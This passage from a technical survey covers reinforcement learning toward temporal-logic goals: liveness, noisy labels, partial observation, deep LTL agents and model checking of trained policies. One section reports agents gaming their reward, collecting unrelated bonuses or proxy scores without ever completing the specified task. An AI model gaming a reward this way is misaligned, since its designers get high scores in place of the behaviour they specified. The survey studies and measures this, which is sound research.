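Without discounting, a penalty of c for each step before the station makes the gap between advancing and waiting exactly c at any distance. But it also changes the route choice. If the episode ends when the robot gets stuck, the corridor adds 20c in penalties compared with the shortcut and improves the chance of success by 0.1. With V = 1, the robot chooses the corridor only if c is below 0.005, which is again the limit r/n. If the penalties continue forever in the stuck state, the corridor is better for any positive c. But in an environment where every policy sometimes fails, all policies then have a value of minus infinity, so comparing their values cannot show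 which is better.

### Treating near-ties as ties

Mungojerrie, the software by Hahn and colleagues, breaks exact ties at random. A program could extend this to a network by choosing at random among all actions whose estimates are within 2ε of the highest. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, these actions always include the best one, so the robot keeps advancing with positive probability, and they never include an action whose true value is more than 4ε below the best.

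At the junction with γ = 0.999, the corridor's value is higher by 0.08, so this rule works for any ε below 0.02. A greedy robot needs errors about 40 times smaller to be sure of advancing in the first corridor cell. The rule fails when a dangerous action is only slightly worse than a safe one, as with the one-in-a-million risk of cutting the corner. It also requires a reliable upper limit on ε. Confirming a limit of 0.02 with the Bellman equation at γ = 0.999 requires showing that the equation's two sides differ by less than 0.00002 in every state.

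## Continuous states, partial observation and wrong labels

The arguments about the product so far assume finitely many pairs of environment and automaton states and an agent that knows which pair it is in. A robot that steers by camera often meets neither condition, because its position varies continuously and the image may not reveal where it is. A program also has to decide from that image whether the label "station" holds. These problems remain even if every value estimate is perfect.

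### Chances that shrink

The earlier proof that a robot with a lasting chance of success eventually succeeds needs a smallest positive transition probability, and an infinite state space may not have one. Suppose a robot has to climb a ramp to the station, and each failed attempt halves its battery charge. If its chance of success is half the remaining charge, it succeeds at attempt t with probability $2^{-(t+1)}$, counting from t = 0. The probability that it never succeeds is

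$$\prod_{t=0}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-(t+1)}\right) = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdots \approx 0.289.$$

The robot has a positive chance of success at every attempt, but a 29% chance of never succeeding. After ten failures, its chance of ever succeeding is only about one in a thousand. Eventual success is certain only if the chances at successive attempts add up to infinity, and this robot's chances add up to 1. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards 0, but their sum is infinite, so the robot would eventually succeed with probability 1.

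Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) give an example for recurrence, a casino that lends without limit. A gambler bets one dollar per round, with a fair coin while solvent and a coin that wins with probability (1 − ε)/2 while in debt. From a debt of w dollars, the chance of ever becoming solvent again is

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^{w}.$$

With ε = 0.1, the chance of recovery is 13% from a debt of 10 dollars and 0.004% from a debt of 50. Recovery is possible from any debt, but the probability of being solvent infinitely often (GF solvent) is 0. Abate and Ichtchenko build their proof certificates on Orey's theorem, which rules out such cases by requiring the chance of returning to a target to be above some fixed positive limit everywhere in a region. Under that condition, a run that visits the region infinitely often also visits the target infinitely often, with probability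 1.

Infinite state spaces also weaken the reward schemes. Kazemi and Soudjani (2020), in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, extended the random-ending scheme by Hahn and colleagues to continuous states. In a finite environment, the undeserved credit for a failing policy shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − ζ. They found a system with a single policy for which this is false. The run starts at the number 2. From n it falls into a trap with probability 1/n and otherwise moves to n + 1, making an accepting visit each time. The fall is certain, so the satisfaction probability is 0, but the average number of accepting visits before it is infinite. The scheme gives this policy a value of

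$$\frac{-(1-\zeta)\ln(1-\zeta)}{\zeta},$$

which is 0.047 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.0069 at ζ = 0.999. (The formula counts the starting state as accepting, although their description of the example does not.) The value does tend to 0, but a tenfold reduction in 1 − ζ makes it only about seven times smaller. They prove proportional convergence if the average number of accepting visits in failing runs has an upper limit that holds for all policies. A learner cannot check this without knowing the transition probabilities.

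They also offer a lower bound on the best satisfaction probability that needs no such limit. The learner minimises the scheme's value for the negated formula and subtracts the result from 1. This works if the automaton for the negation is deterministic. But the negation of GF station is FG not-station, whose LDBA has a jump. If the minimising learner also controls the jump, it can choose never to jump, which makes the value 0 and the bound 1, even for a robot that is certain to get stuck.

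### Dividing the space into cells

A designer can make a continuous environment finite by dividing it into cells and treating all positions in a cell alike. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz condition: shifting the current state by a distance x changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most Kx, for some constant K. Suppose the cells have side h and the labels are the same throughout each cell. Each step then adds an error of at most Kh, so the satisfaction probability of a formula with a deadline of N steps is wrong by at most

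$$N K h.$$

Dividing a unit cube in d dimensions takes $(1/h)^d$ cells. With N = 100 and K = 1, an error of at most 0.01 requires h = 0.0001, which means $10^8$ cells in two dimensions, $10^{16}$ in four and $10^{24}$ in six. Doubling the deadline multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$.

A liveness property has no deadline, so this bound eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Kazemi and Soudjani likewise point out that the error bounds in earlier work that divided the space into cells apply only to finite-horizon properties. A better calculation would not solve this problem. Suppose the patrol loop runs beside a stairwell, and the risk of falling rises gradually from 0 as the robot gets closer to the edge. A cell may contain both positions with no risk and positions with a risk of one in a million. If the designer uses a position with no risk to represent the whole cell, the finite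 model satisfies GF station with probability 1, while the real robot may satisfy it with probability 0. A sound proof based on cells must show that a fall is impossible from every position in the cell and that the chance of reaching the station stays above a fixed limit.

The Lipschitz condition can also fail. In the cart-pole model that Kazemi and Soudjani use as a test case, random noise affects only the pole's angular velocity. Two carts that start at the same speed but in slightly different positions are certain to end up in different places, so some event has probability 1 for one cart and 0 for the other, however close they start. Kazemi and Soudjani's method needs neither cells nor continuity, but it guarantees only convergence as ζ approaches 1, not an error that one can calculate in advance. They add that nobody has proved that an optimal policy always exists in such spaces, although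 policies arbitrarily close to optimal do.

### Acting on a belief

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not identify it. It can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over states. After taking action a and observing o, it updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\Omega(s',o)\sum_s P(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}\Omega(s'',o)\sum_s P(s,a,s'')\,b(s)},$$

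where Ω(s′, o) is the probability of observing o in state s′.

Suppose the robot at the junction has taken the shortcut, so it has a 90% chance of being on the loop and a 10% chance of being stuck. Its camera recognises the station on 80% of passes, and all its other images look the same as those from the stuck state. If the robot doesn't see the station in the time one lap takes, its belief that it is on the loop falls to 64%. The belief falls to 26% after two lap times without a sighting and to 7% after three. It keeps changing with each further lap time without a sighting, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs even though the environment has only 32 states.

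*Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) pairs each belief with an automaton state. The agent knows both, so this product is an ordinary MDP, but it has infinitely many states and a table cannot hold its values. The labels test the belief, for example "the robot is at the station with probability above 0.8". A formula about beliefs can therefore have a different probability of being satisfied than the same formula about the world. Suppose a robot has parked for good in a room that is the station with probability 0.9, and no observation can tell it whether the room is the station. It satisfies "infinitely often, probably at the station" with probability 1, but GF station with probability 0.9. The paper's equations also fix the value at 1 as soon as the run reaches an accepting pair, which is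 right for F goal but not for GF station.

*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) defines the formula over the environment's actual states. It first combines the hidden environment state with the automaton state, and the agent then holds a belief over the resulting pairs. The automaton state may also be hidden.

Optimal policies on beliefs may need unbounded memory, and they may not exist. Suppose a robot faces two doors, one leading to the station and the other to a pit. It can listen as often as it likes, and each time it hears the right answer with probability 0.8. If it opens a door once one answer leads by m, it chooses wrongly with probability $1/(1+4^m)$, which is 1.5% for m = 3 and 0.1% for m = 5. A larger m always lowers the error but requires counting further, and no policy succeeds with probability 1. After listening once more, the robot can still bring its probability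 of success as close to 1 as it likes, so the true value of listening is always 1. The value of opening a door now is less than 1. A robot that acts greedily on the true values therefore listens forever and never reaches the station.

Zhou and colleagues note that no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy satisfies a Büchi condition in a POMDP with positive probability, or compute the highest such probability. But an algorithm can decide whether some policy satisfies it with probability 1. The answer depends only on which states have positive belief, so it is enough to check a finite number of sets of states. The check may still take a long time, since 32 states have more than four billion non-empty subsets.

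Their method finds "winning supports", which are sets of states where a single policy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the set. It then rewards the agent according to the highest probability its belief assigns to any one of these sets. Adding the probabilities across sets would be unsound, because the policy for one set may turn left where the policy for another turns right. In their toy example, the agent must visit either of two states infinitely often and avoid two others. An earlier method, which rewards any state from which a fully informed agent could succeed, reported a success probability of 1 but achieved 0. Their policy achieves at least 0.8.

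Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on grids where the agent must visit a goal infinitely often and avoid traps. The success probability was 0.53 on a 50 × 50 grid, 0.31 on a 100 × 100 grid and 0.06 on a 120 × 120 grid. On the smallest grid, the score for reaching the goal just once was 0.33, even though every run that visits the goal infinitely often also reaches it once. The low figures therefore partly reflect an incomplete search. The method needs a known model of the environment, and they leave learning without a model to future work.

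### One false label

A labelling program can also be wrong without any indication of doubt. Suppose it reports "station" falsely with probability q at each step, independently of other steps. The probability of at least one false report in T steps is

$$1-(1-q)^T,$$

which tends to 1 for every positive q. With q = 0.001, it is 9.5% after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000.

For F station, a single false report of the station moves the automaton to its accepting state permanently, so a policy that reads the automaton state has no further incentive to look for the station. For GF station, the automaton returns to $q_0$ at the next step, so a single false report has no lasting effect. Similarly, if the robot at the crossroads wrongly registers a visit to office A, it goes to B too early and then returns to A as usual.

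Recovery from one error does not protect against errors that keep coming:

| Formula | Effect of one wrong label | Independent errors at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| F station | A false "station" makes the automaton accept permanently | The automaton accepts every run with probability 1 |
| GF station | None in the long run | The automaton accepts even a stuck robot with probability 1 |
| FG up (LDBA) | A false "down" after the jump makes it reject permanently | The automaton rejects every run with probability 1 |
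| G ¬pit | A false "pit" makes it reject permanently | The automaton rejects every run with probability 1 |

For GF station, eventual discounting works better than ordinary discounting when the labels are correct, but worse when they include false visits. It ignores the time between visits, so a stuck robot with one false visit per thousand steps earns the same value as a robot on the patrol loop. The shortcut and the corridor then have equal value. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per visit, being stuck is worth about 0.1 and the loop about 10.

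Missed visits do much less harm to GF station. If the program recognises each visit with some fixed positive probability, infinitely many real visits still produce infinitely many labels.

More readings can help if their errors are independent. The robot could stop at each apparent station and take a majority vote, using more readings each time. If each reading is wrong 20% of the time, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks exponentially with the number of readings. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many votes are wrong. The growing delays don't violate GF station, because it sets no limit on the time between visits. But the camera may mistake a particular poster for the station in every reading, and then voting doesn't help.

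### Tracking an uncertain automaton state

An agent can keep a probability for every automaton state instead of trusting each label. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) assigns each edge of the product the total probability of the labels that trigger that move. Its planner searches for a low-cost policy with a non-zero chance of reaching an accepting state, which is a weak guarantee.

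*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of tracking a reward machine's state. The naive method treats the most likely label as true. Independent belief updating weights each possible label by its probability and assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Temporal dependency modelling predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent network.

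The independence assumption can fail badly. In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot tell gold from worthless pyrite. If it digs k times in a cell that it thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold, independent updating gives a probability of

$$1-0.7^k$$

that it has found some. This is 83% after five digs, although the true figure is still 30%. The trained agent duly dug in the same places again and again.

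In a second task, a cleaning robot had to finish three kitchen chores, each of which was already done with probability one third. By the same arithmetic, after ten steps outside the kitchen the robot assigned 98% probability to each chore being done, so it learned to wander around outside. The naive method handled the kitchen correctly but failed at a traffic light. The agent reversed through the crossing, where it could not see the light, because the method recorded no violation when the probability of red was below one half.

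Temporal dependency modelling performed about as well as an agent with the true labels, averaged over eight runs per task. Its networks first learned from 2,000 episodes with correct labels and machine states. In a third task, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of the right colour, all three methods learned good policies. Their labels were least reliable near the edge of the pillar's detection range, and Li and colleagues think the agent learned to drive closer to the pillar.

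Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, studied agents that have to learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. They point out how little a good sensor may prove when the event is rare. In a grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines, a sensor that is right 99% of the time gives a probability of only 65% that the robot has found coffee:

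$$\frac{0.99\times 2/108}{0.99\times 2/108+0.01\times 106/108}\approx 0.65.$$

Parac and colleagues' method keeps a belief over machine states and gives less weight to doubtful histories when it learns the machine. It solved most of their tasks even when a detection was right only 80% of the time, while a learner that ignored the noise did much worse. At 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in sequence, began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to error-free examples of success becoming exponentially rarer as the sequence grows.

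In one experiment, false labels accumulated as they do in the formula for F station. All the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, and each step slightly raised the belief that the robot had already finished. The program ended the episode once its belief that the machine was in a final state reached 50%, which sometimes happened before the robot had finished. An agent with the correct, handwritten machine did worse than one with a learned machine in which this belief grew more slowly.

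Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person supervises it. This lets the learner correct a machine that noisy labels have distorted. For GF station, nobody can ever report that a run has succeeded. A simulator that knows the robot's true position could still supply correct labels during training.

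## What deep agents trained on temporal formulas have achieved

Neural agents trained on temporal formulas often work well in simulation, even though the theorems for exact tables don't cover them. The best agents of 2025 and 2026 succeed in well over 90% of runs on many finite tasks, including tasks with formulas that were not used in training. There is much less evidence about liveness, because every experiment ends after a fixed number of steps.

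Hasanbeig, Abate, Kroening and colleagues built some of the first deep systems of this kind between 2018 and 2020. They started with neural fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly refits value networks to stored experience, and used one network for each automaton state. They then moved to a modular actor-critic design, in which each automaton state has its own policy and value networks. Their test cases included simulated Mars rovers. Each set of networks was specific to one formula, because a new formula brings new automaton states.

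### From automaton to network

DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, trains one policy for all formulas over a given set of labels. It searches the formula's LDBA for paths that lead to an accepting cycle and converts each path into a list of steps. Each step contains the labels that move the automaton along the path and the labels that move it off the path. For GF A ∧ GF B, the list is "reach A, reach B", repeated a fixed number of times. One network encodes the labels in each step, and a recurrent network then processes the list in reverse, so that the next goal comes last and influences the output most.

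The agent trains on random short lists instead of formulas. It earns 1 for completing a list and loses 1 if it meets a label it should avoid. The lists get harder as the agent improves. At run time, the agent uses its learned value function to pick the most promising list for the current automaton state, then follows that list until the state changes.

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that such agents struggle with lists longer than those in training. Their system, GenZ-LTL, gives the network only the next subgoal. It also treats the labels to avoid as a hard constraint instead of a penalty in the reward. A second value function estimates the worst violation ahead, and a learned weight, which varies from state to state, balances that estimate against progress. Where the sensors allow, the system merges the readings for each colour into two, one for what to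 reach and one for what to avoid, so "reach green, avoid blue" and "reach yellow, avoid red" become the same problem. If the agent doesn't reach a subgoal in time, it switches to another.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) introduced StructLTL, which goes back to whole lists of steps but writes each step as a short Boolean formula. With four labels a, b, c and d, for example, "a and not c" replaces a list of four label combinations. An attention mechanism lets later goals affect how the agent pursues the current one.

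Other systems train a new network for each formula and use the automaton mainly to reward the agent more often. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) describes CyclER, which lists the paths to accepting states and the cycles between them. After each episode, CyclER finds the path or cycle on which the agent got furthest. If that path or cycle has n transitions, the agent earns 1/n for each one it completed, at most once per visit to an accepting state. In a variant for harder environments, the agent also earns reward for getting closer to the next transition.

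*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) adds the current subgoals to the network's input. This lets ACQL use hindsight replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. A second network predicts whether an action will ever lead to a safety violation, and the agent picks the highest-valued action among those predicted to be safe. ACQL needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle FG up.

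Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, train an agent without an automaton. One network predicts from the history so far whether the agent will satisfy the formula later in the episode. A second network chooses the actions, using the first network's internal features in place of the automaton state. On two robot tasks, a simple classifier recovered the true automaton state from the first network's hidden state more than 99% of the time.

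### Which theorems apply to the trained networks

None of the theorems in these papers covers the network that training produces:

| System | What the theorem says | Why it does not cover the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLTL | The policy with the highest value under eventual discounting has close to the best satisfaction probability, averaged over formulas | It concerns an ideal optimum, and the experiments use ordinary discounting |
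| CyclER | A policy that maximises the shaped reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability if γ is high enough | It concerns an ideal optimum and assumes a limit on accepting visits in failing runs |
| ACQL | The value and safety estimates converge to the correct ones with probability 1 | It assumes finitely many states and actions, while the experiments use networks and continuous states |
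| Actor-Predictor | If the predictor is accurate enough, some policy that uses its features is optimal | It does not show that training finds this policy |

The method sections for GenZ-LTL and StructLTL contain no theorem. Jackermeier and colleagues say only that their training reward approximates the goal of maximising the probability of satisfying the formula.

Even for an ideal optimum, the conditions can be demanding. If failing runs make at most M accepting visits, the CyclER theorem requires

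$$\gamma \ge (1-\varepsilon)^{1/(M+1)}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the theorem gives ε = 0.01 only if M is 0.

The Actor-Predictor theorem assumes that, from the same position, different automaton states lead to clearly different chances of future success. A robot that reliably serves both offices from the crossroads breaks this assumption. It will complete another round with probability 1 whichever office is next, so the prediction contains no information about which way to turn. The fixed episode length can make the chances differ, but mainly near the end of an episode, when time may run out.

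### Success and violations on finite tasks

Most of the evidence for the multi-formula agents comes from two simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with randomly placed letters. In ZoneEnv, a robot with continuous controls and distance sensors drives between randomly placed coloured zones. A typical ZoneEnv task is to reach green, then reach yellow without touching blue in between, and visit magenta at some point.

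Jackermeier and Abate trained five networks per environment from different random starting points ("seeds") and ran each for 500 episodes per formula. DeepLTL succeeded in 97–100% of episodes on five LetterWorld formulas and 90–98% on six ZoneEnv formulas. GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that trains policies for single goals and chains them, achieved 82–100% and 85–89% on the same sets. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton has 656 states, but 82% of the time on a much shorter formula that requires avoiding five letters at once.

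Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with DeepLTL on 16 formulas, using five seeds and 100 runs per seed. They reported violations separately from successes, so one can work out how many runs did neither:

| Formulas | Agent | Satisfied | Violated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, four from the DeepLTL tests | DeepLTL | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| | GenZ-LTL | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| LetterWorld, four harder | DeepLTL | 76% | 1% | 23% |
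| | GenZ-LTL | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| ZoneEnv, four from the DeepLTL tests | DeepLTL | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| | GenZ-LTL | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| ZoneEnv, four harder | DeepLTL | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| | GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 1% |

In most of DeepLTL's failures, the agent broke no rule but ran out of time before finishing the task. These are liveness failures, and the figures don't show whether the agent would have finished with more time.

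DeepLTL also did worse on LetterWorld here than in its developers' own tests. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues removed the randomness from the agents' actions for testing, while DeepLTL as described samples its actions at random. Without that randomness, an agent can keep repeating a wrong move that it would otherwise have escaped by chance, like the robot that waits in the corridor. Different time limits could also explain the gap.

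Agents that see only the next subgoal can do worse when a task requires planning ahead. Jackermeier and colleagues changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one, and tested ten seeds with 512 episodes each. On three tasks that required planning around this rule, GenZ-LTL, which sees only the next subgoal, succeeded 49–65% of the time, DeepLTL 78–89% and StructLTL 92–94%. On the other five tasks, GenZ-LTL and StructLTL were about equally good. In a warehouse where the robot moves crates and vases, StructLTL succeeded 80–99% of the time and DeepLTL 52–99%. When the tests required three conditions to hold at once, after training with at most two, StructLTL succeeded 77–97% of the time and DeepLTL 4–78%.

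ACQL learns one formula at a time. Manganaris and colleagues tested it on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five seeds and 16 episodes of 1,000 steps per seed. It succeeded 91.5% of the time on average over the finite tasks, but only 12.9% without hindsight replay.

An average success rate can hide large differences between networks. In one task, the point mass had to avoid an obstacle until it reached its first goal and then go on to a second. ACQL's success rate was 60%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points across the five seeds. These numbers are possible only if three of the networks succeeded in every episode and the other two in none, even though all five were trained with the same algorithm, environment and formula.

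### Accepting visits in longer runs

No finite run can satisfy GF blue ∧ GF green, so researchers usually count accepting visits instead. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL averaged 4.2 complete rounds of the two zones per episode, and GCRL-LTL averaged 3.1. With a third zone to visit and a fourth to avoid, DeepLTL averaged 1.7 and GCRL-LTL 1.3. StructLTL had the highest count on 16 of 18 infinite-horizon tasks, but on the first three of these it made only three to five accepting visits in 1,000 steps.

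For FG blue, Jackermeier and Abate counted how many steps the robot stayed in the blue zone after taking the automaton's jump, which commits it to staying for good. The robot stayed for an average of 563 steps with DeepLTL and 266 with GCRL-LTL. These averages don't show how often the robot was still in the zone at the end.

Guo and colleagues ran the agents for ten times the length of a training episode. On three ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL broke the safety part of the formula in 3–7% of runs, DeepLTL in 13–39% and GCRL-LTL in 14–40%. GenZ-LTL also made more accepting visits on average, but these averages leave out the runs with violations. On the task with the 7% violation rate, it averaged 55 accepting visits. If the risk per step stays constant, 52% of runs ten times as long as these would contain a violation, and an infinite run would contain one with probability 1, so the policy would have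 a satisfaction probability of 0 despite its good results on both measures.

ACQL's infinite task was to alternate between two goals forever without entering a forbidden region. Manganaris and colleagues counted a run as a success if it completed at least one full loop and stayed safe for 1,000 steps. The success rates were 62.5% for the point mass, 82.5% for the quadcopter and 77.5% for the four-legged robot, while both comparison methods scored 0%. This shows a large improvement in learning, but a robot that stopped after its first loop and stayed safe would also count as a success.

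Brozovich and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot on a formula with two recurring goals, a conditional goal and two safety rules. Episodes lasted 135 seconds. Over five seeds, Actor-Predictor's average reward was 0.091, against 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for the relabelling method by Voloshin and colleagues. The agent earned reward each time it completed the task again, so average reward depends on both speed and reliability and can't be read as a satisfaction or violation rate.

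### High reward without satisfying the formula

Shah and colleagues gave agents two objectives at once: satisfy a formula and collect an unrelated reward. In FlatWorld, a two-dimensional plane, the agent had to visit red, green and yellow regions infinitely often and never enter the blue one. Small purple regions paid a bonus. The table shows averages over 50 runs, using the best policies found during training:

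| Environment | Agent | Accepting visits | Other reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlatWorld | CyclER | 2.0 | 45.3 |
| | Relabelling method | 0.0 | 103.4 |
| Pressing two buttons repeatedly | CyclER | 2.6 | 30.4 |
| | Relabelling method | 0.0 | 118.8 |

The agents trained with relabelling collected two to four times as much bonus reward but never completed the task. They received bonuses from the start of training, but no reward for the formula until they had visited all three regions. Some found a cluster of purple regions and stayed there.

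Giving the formula more weight can prevent this. Shah and colleagues prove that the formula takes priority once its weight exceeds a threshold, but the threshold depends on the gap in value between the best policies and the rest, which is usually unknown, so they chose the weight by trial and error. In FlatWorld, even CyclER made no accepting visits with a weight of 100, but it made two per run with a weight of 300.

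Removing the bonus did not fully solve the problem for the relabelling method. In one FlatWorld run, the agent earned a reward for GF by visiting all three regions, but then turned around and made no obvious progress towards visiting them all again.

Rewards derived from the formula can mislead agents too. Shah and colleagues also tested two methods that use distances to the relevant regions to score how close a run comes to satisfying a formula. Agents learned to raise these scores but made no accepting visits. For a task that repeats forever, such a score may barely differ between a run that reaches one region and a run that completes several rounds.

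The ACQL experiments show a similar mismatch between reward and success on a finite task, in which the point mass had to visit two goals in order. Reward counted the steps spent near the final goal. A method based on reward machines earned a reward of 91 but succeeded in 0% of runs, while a method that trains a separate policy for each subgoal earned 11 and succeeded in 98.8%.

### What a thousand clean runs can establish

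Suppose we test a finished policy in N independent runs and see no failures. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^N$. Values of p that make this chance less than 5% are implausible, which leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

With N = 1,000, the failure rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. The 16 simulated runs in which ACQL steered a robot arm to three goals without a failure give a limit of only 17%. (Manganaris and colleagues also ran this policy on a real arm.)

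The calculation applies to one policy, tested under the conditions in which it will operate. If the 1,000 runs come from five networks with 200 runs each, the limit for any one network is 1.5%. Changing the conditions can greatly change the success rate. GCRL-LTL succeeded in 85–89% of runs on the ZoneEnv formulas with randomly placed zones, but in 9.2% of runs on a layout that Jackermeier and Abate built to make the agent choose between a safe target and a risky one. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of runs on that layout.

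The limit means different things for different types of formula. A run that reaches the station satisfies F station whatever happens next, so if all 1,000 runs reach it, the satisfaction probability is above 99.7% at the same confidence level. The success rates on finite tasks are evidence of this kind. They may underestimate the satisfaction probability, since some unfinished runs might have succeeded later.

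For GF station, the tester has to replace the formula with a property that can be checked in a finite run, such as "at least three visits in 1,000 steps". A thousand runs without a failure then show that this finite property holds with probability above 99.7%, but they don't test what happens after step 1,000.

The corner-cutting robot, with its one-in-a-million risk per lap, would complete about 100,000 laps in 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The chance that the robot never falls in any of them is

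$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.90.$$

The robot will probably pass the whole test, yet it satisfies GF station with probability 0.

The test can also reject a good policy. The robot that prefers waiting in the corridor but acts at random 1% of the time satisfies GF station with probability 1. But it needs 4,000 steps on average to cross the corridor, so it would almost never reach the loop within 1,000 steps.

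Longer tests reduce both problems but don't remove them, because a test of any fixed length can miss a rarer accident or a slower success. Ruling out the accident requires information about the environment that the runs don't provide. In a finite environment, a lower limit on the transition probabilities is enough. With a limit of 0.0001, a loop with an exit would have at most a 0.005% chance of lasting 100,000 laps without a fall, so the clean runs would be strong evidence that the loop has no exit. Continuous environments may have no such limit, so this argument doesn't apply to most of the environments researchers use to test deep agents.

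## Checking a trained network against a liveness property

A test run doesn't show what a policy does after it ends, but a proof can cover the whole infinite run. A trained network is a fixed function from inputs to actions, so one can analyse its behaviour even if it was poorly trained and its value estimates are wrong. A proof still requires a description of how the environment responds to each action.

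Most tools for verifying trained policies don't address liveness. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares the main tools, with columns for robustness and safety but none for liveness. Nearly all of them check single decisions, such as whether the network ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Only three cover longer behaviour: a method using Lyapunov functions, which decrease as a system approaches its goal; a run-time monitor using barrier functions, which only keep a system out of unsafe states; and a temporal-logic method that Hasanbeig and colleagues published in 2019. Of these, Lyapunov functions and temporal logic can express that an agent reaches its goal. A few tools outside the comparison also prove liveness properties.

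### Following the network through every state

If the environment is finite and known, a program can work out everything the policy might do. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a tool that does this together with the model checker Storm:

1. Start in the initial state and ask the network for its action.
2. Add every state to which that action can lead, with its probability.
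3. Repeat this for each new state until no new ones appear.

The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP with no choices left. If the policy uses an automaton as memory, each state of the chain includes the automaton state.

With probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. The probability of GF station is therefore the probability of reaching such a set that contains the station. This is simpler than the end-component analysis of the full product because the checker doesn't have to search for the best action.

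A network that chooses the corridor at the junction and always advances gives a chain of 31 states and a satisfaction probability of 1. If a tiny value error makes it wait in the seventh cell, the run never leaves that cell, so the chain has only eight states and the probability is 0. The check also gives 0 for the corner-cutting robot, which would probably pass a thousand test runs of a thousand steps each. The calculation depends on the network's choice of action in each state, but not on its value estimates or the discount factor.

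The policy need not come from reinforcement learning. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had large language models write the weights of small networks directly and checked the networks with the same tool. In the main experiment, all 18 networks reached their goals with the highest possible probability. A further experiment added a requirement about fuel reserves. In one run, a round of corrections raised the network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but made it violate the requirement. As with the waiting robot, a few wrong actions can break a requirement even when most actions are right. The language model then repaired the network using feedback from the model checker. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of check to language models that choose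 the actions themselves.

The size of the network hardly matters, because the tool only has to evaluate it once per reachable state. The limit is the size of the chain. Gross, Jansen and colleagues tested an agent that has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

| Grid | States in the chain | Transitions | Time to build the chain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
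| 10 × 10 | 1.00 million | 29 million | 52 minutes | checked in 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 1.77 million | 52 million | 65 minutes | checked in 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 2.99 million | 89 million | 110 minutes | failed |

The number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's side length, because each state includes two coordinates each for the agent and the two obstacles. On the 10 × 10 grid, a third obstacle would multiply the number of states by 100.

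Fixing the actions does make the model smaller. The full MDP for the 10 × 10 grid has 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it. In a taxi task, fixing the actions cut the number of states from 8,576 to 252. A policy that gives every action a positive probability would lose this reduction, because its chain contains every state the agent could reach by any sequence of actions. The randomness that protects GF station against value errors therefore makes the property harder to check.

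The tool can also allow for coarse sensors. If a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, Gross and colleagues permit every action the network would choose at any of these levels. The model checker then computes the best and worst cases.

This approach requires a complete model of the environment, including the transition probabilities, but checking whether the satisfaction probability is exactly 1 requires only knowing which transitions are possible. The user of COOL-MC writes the model by hand, and the tool does not check that it matches the agent's training environment. If the user leaves the stairwell out of the model, the tool computes a satisfaction probability of 1 for the corner-cutting robot.

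### Looking for a bad cycle

When positions vary continuously, a program cannot check every state individually, but a neural-network verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once. It takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, and either finds an input that meets the first condition and whose output meets the second, or proves that none exists. For networks built from rectified linear units, which output max(0, z), this problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

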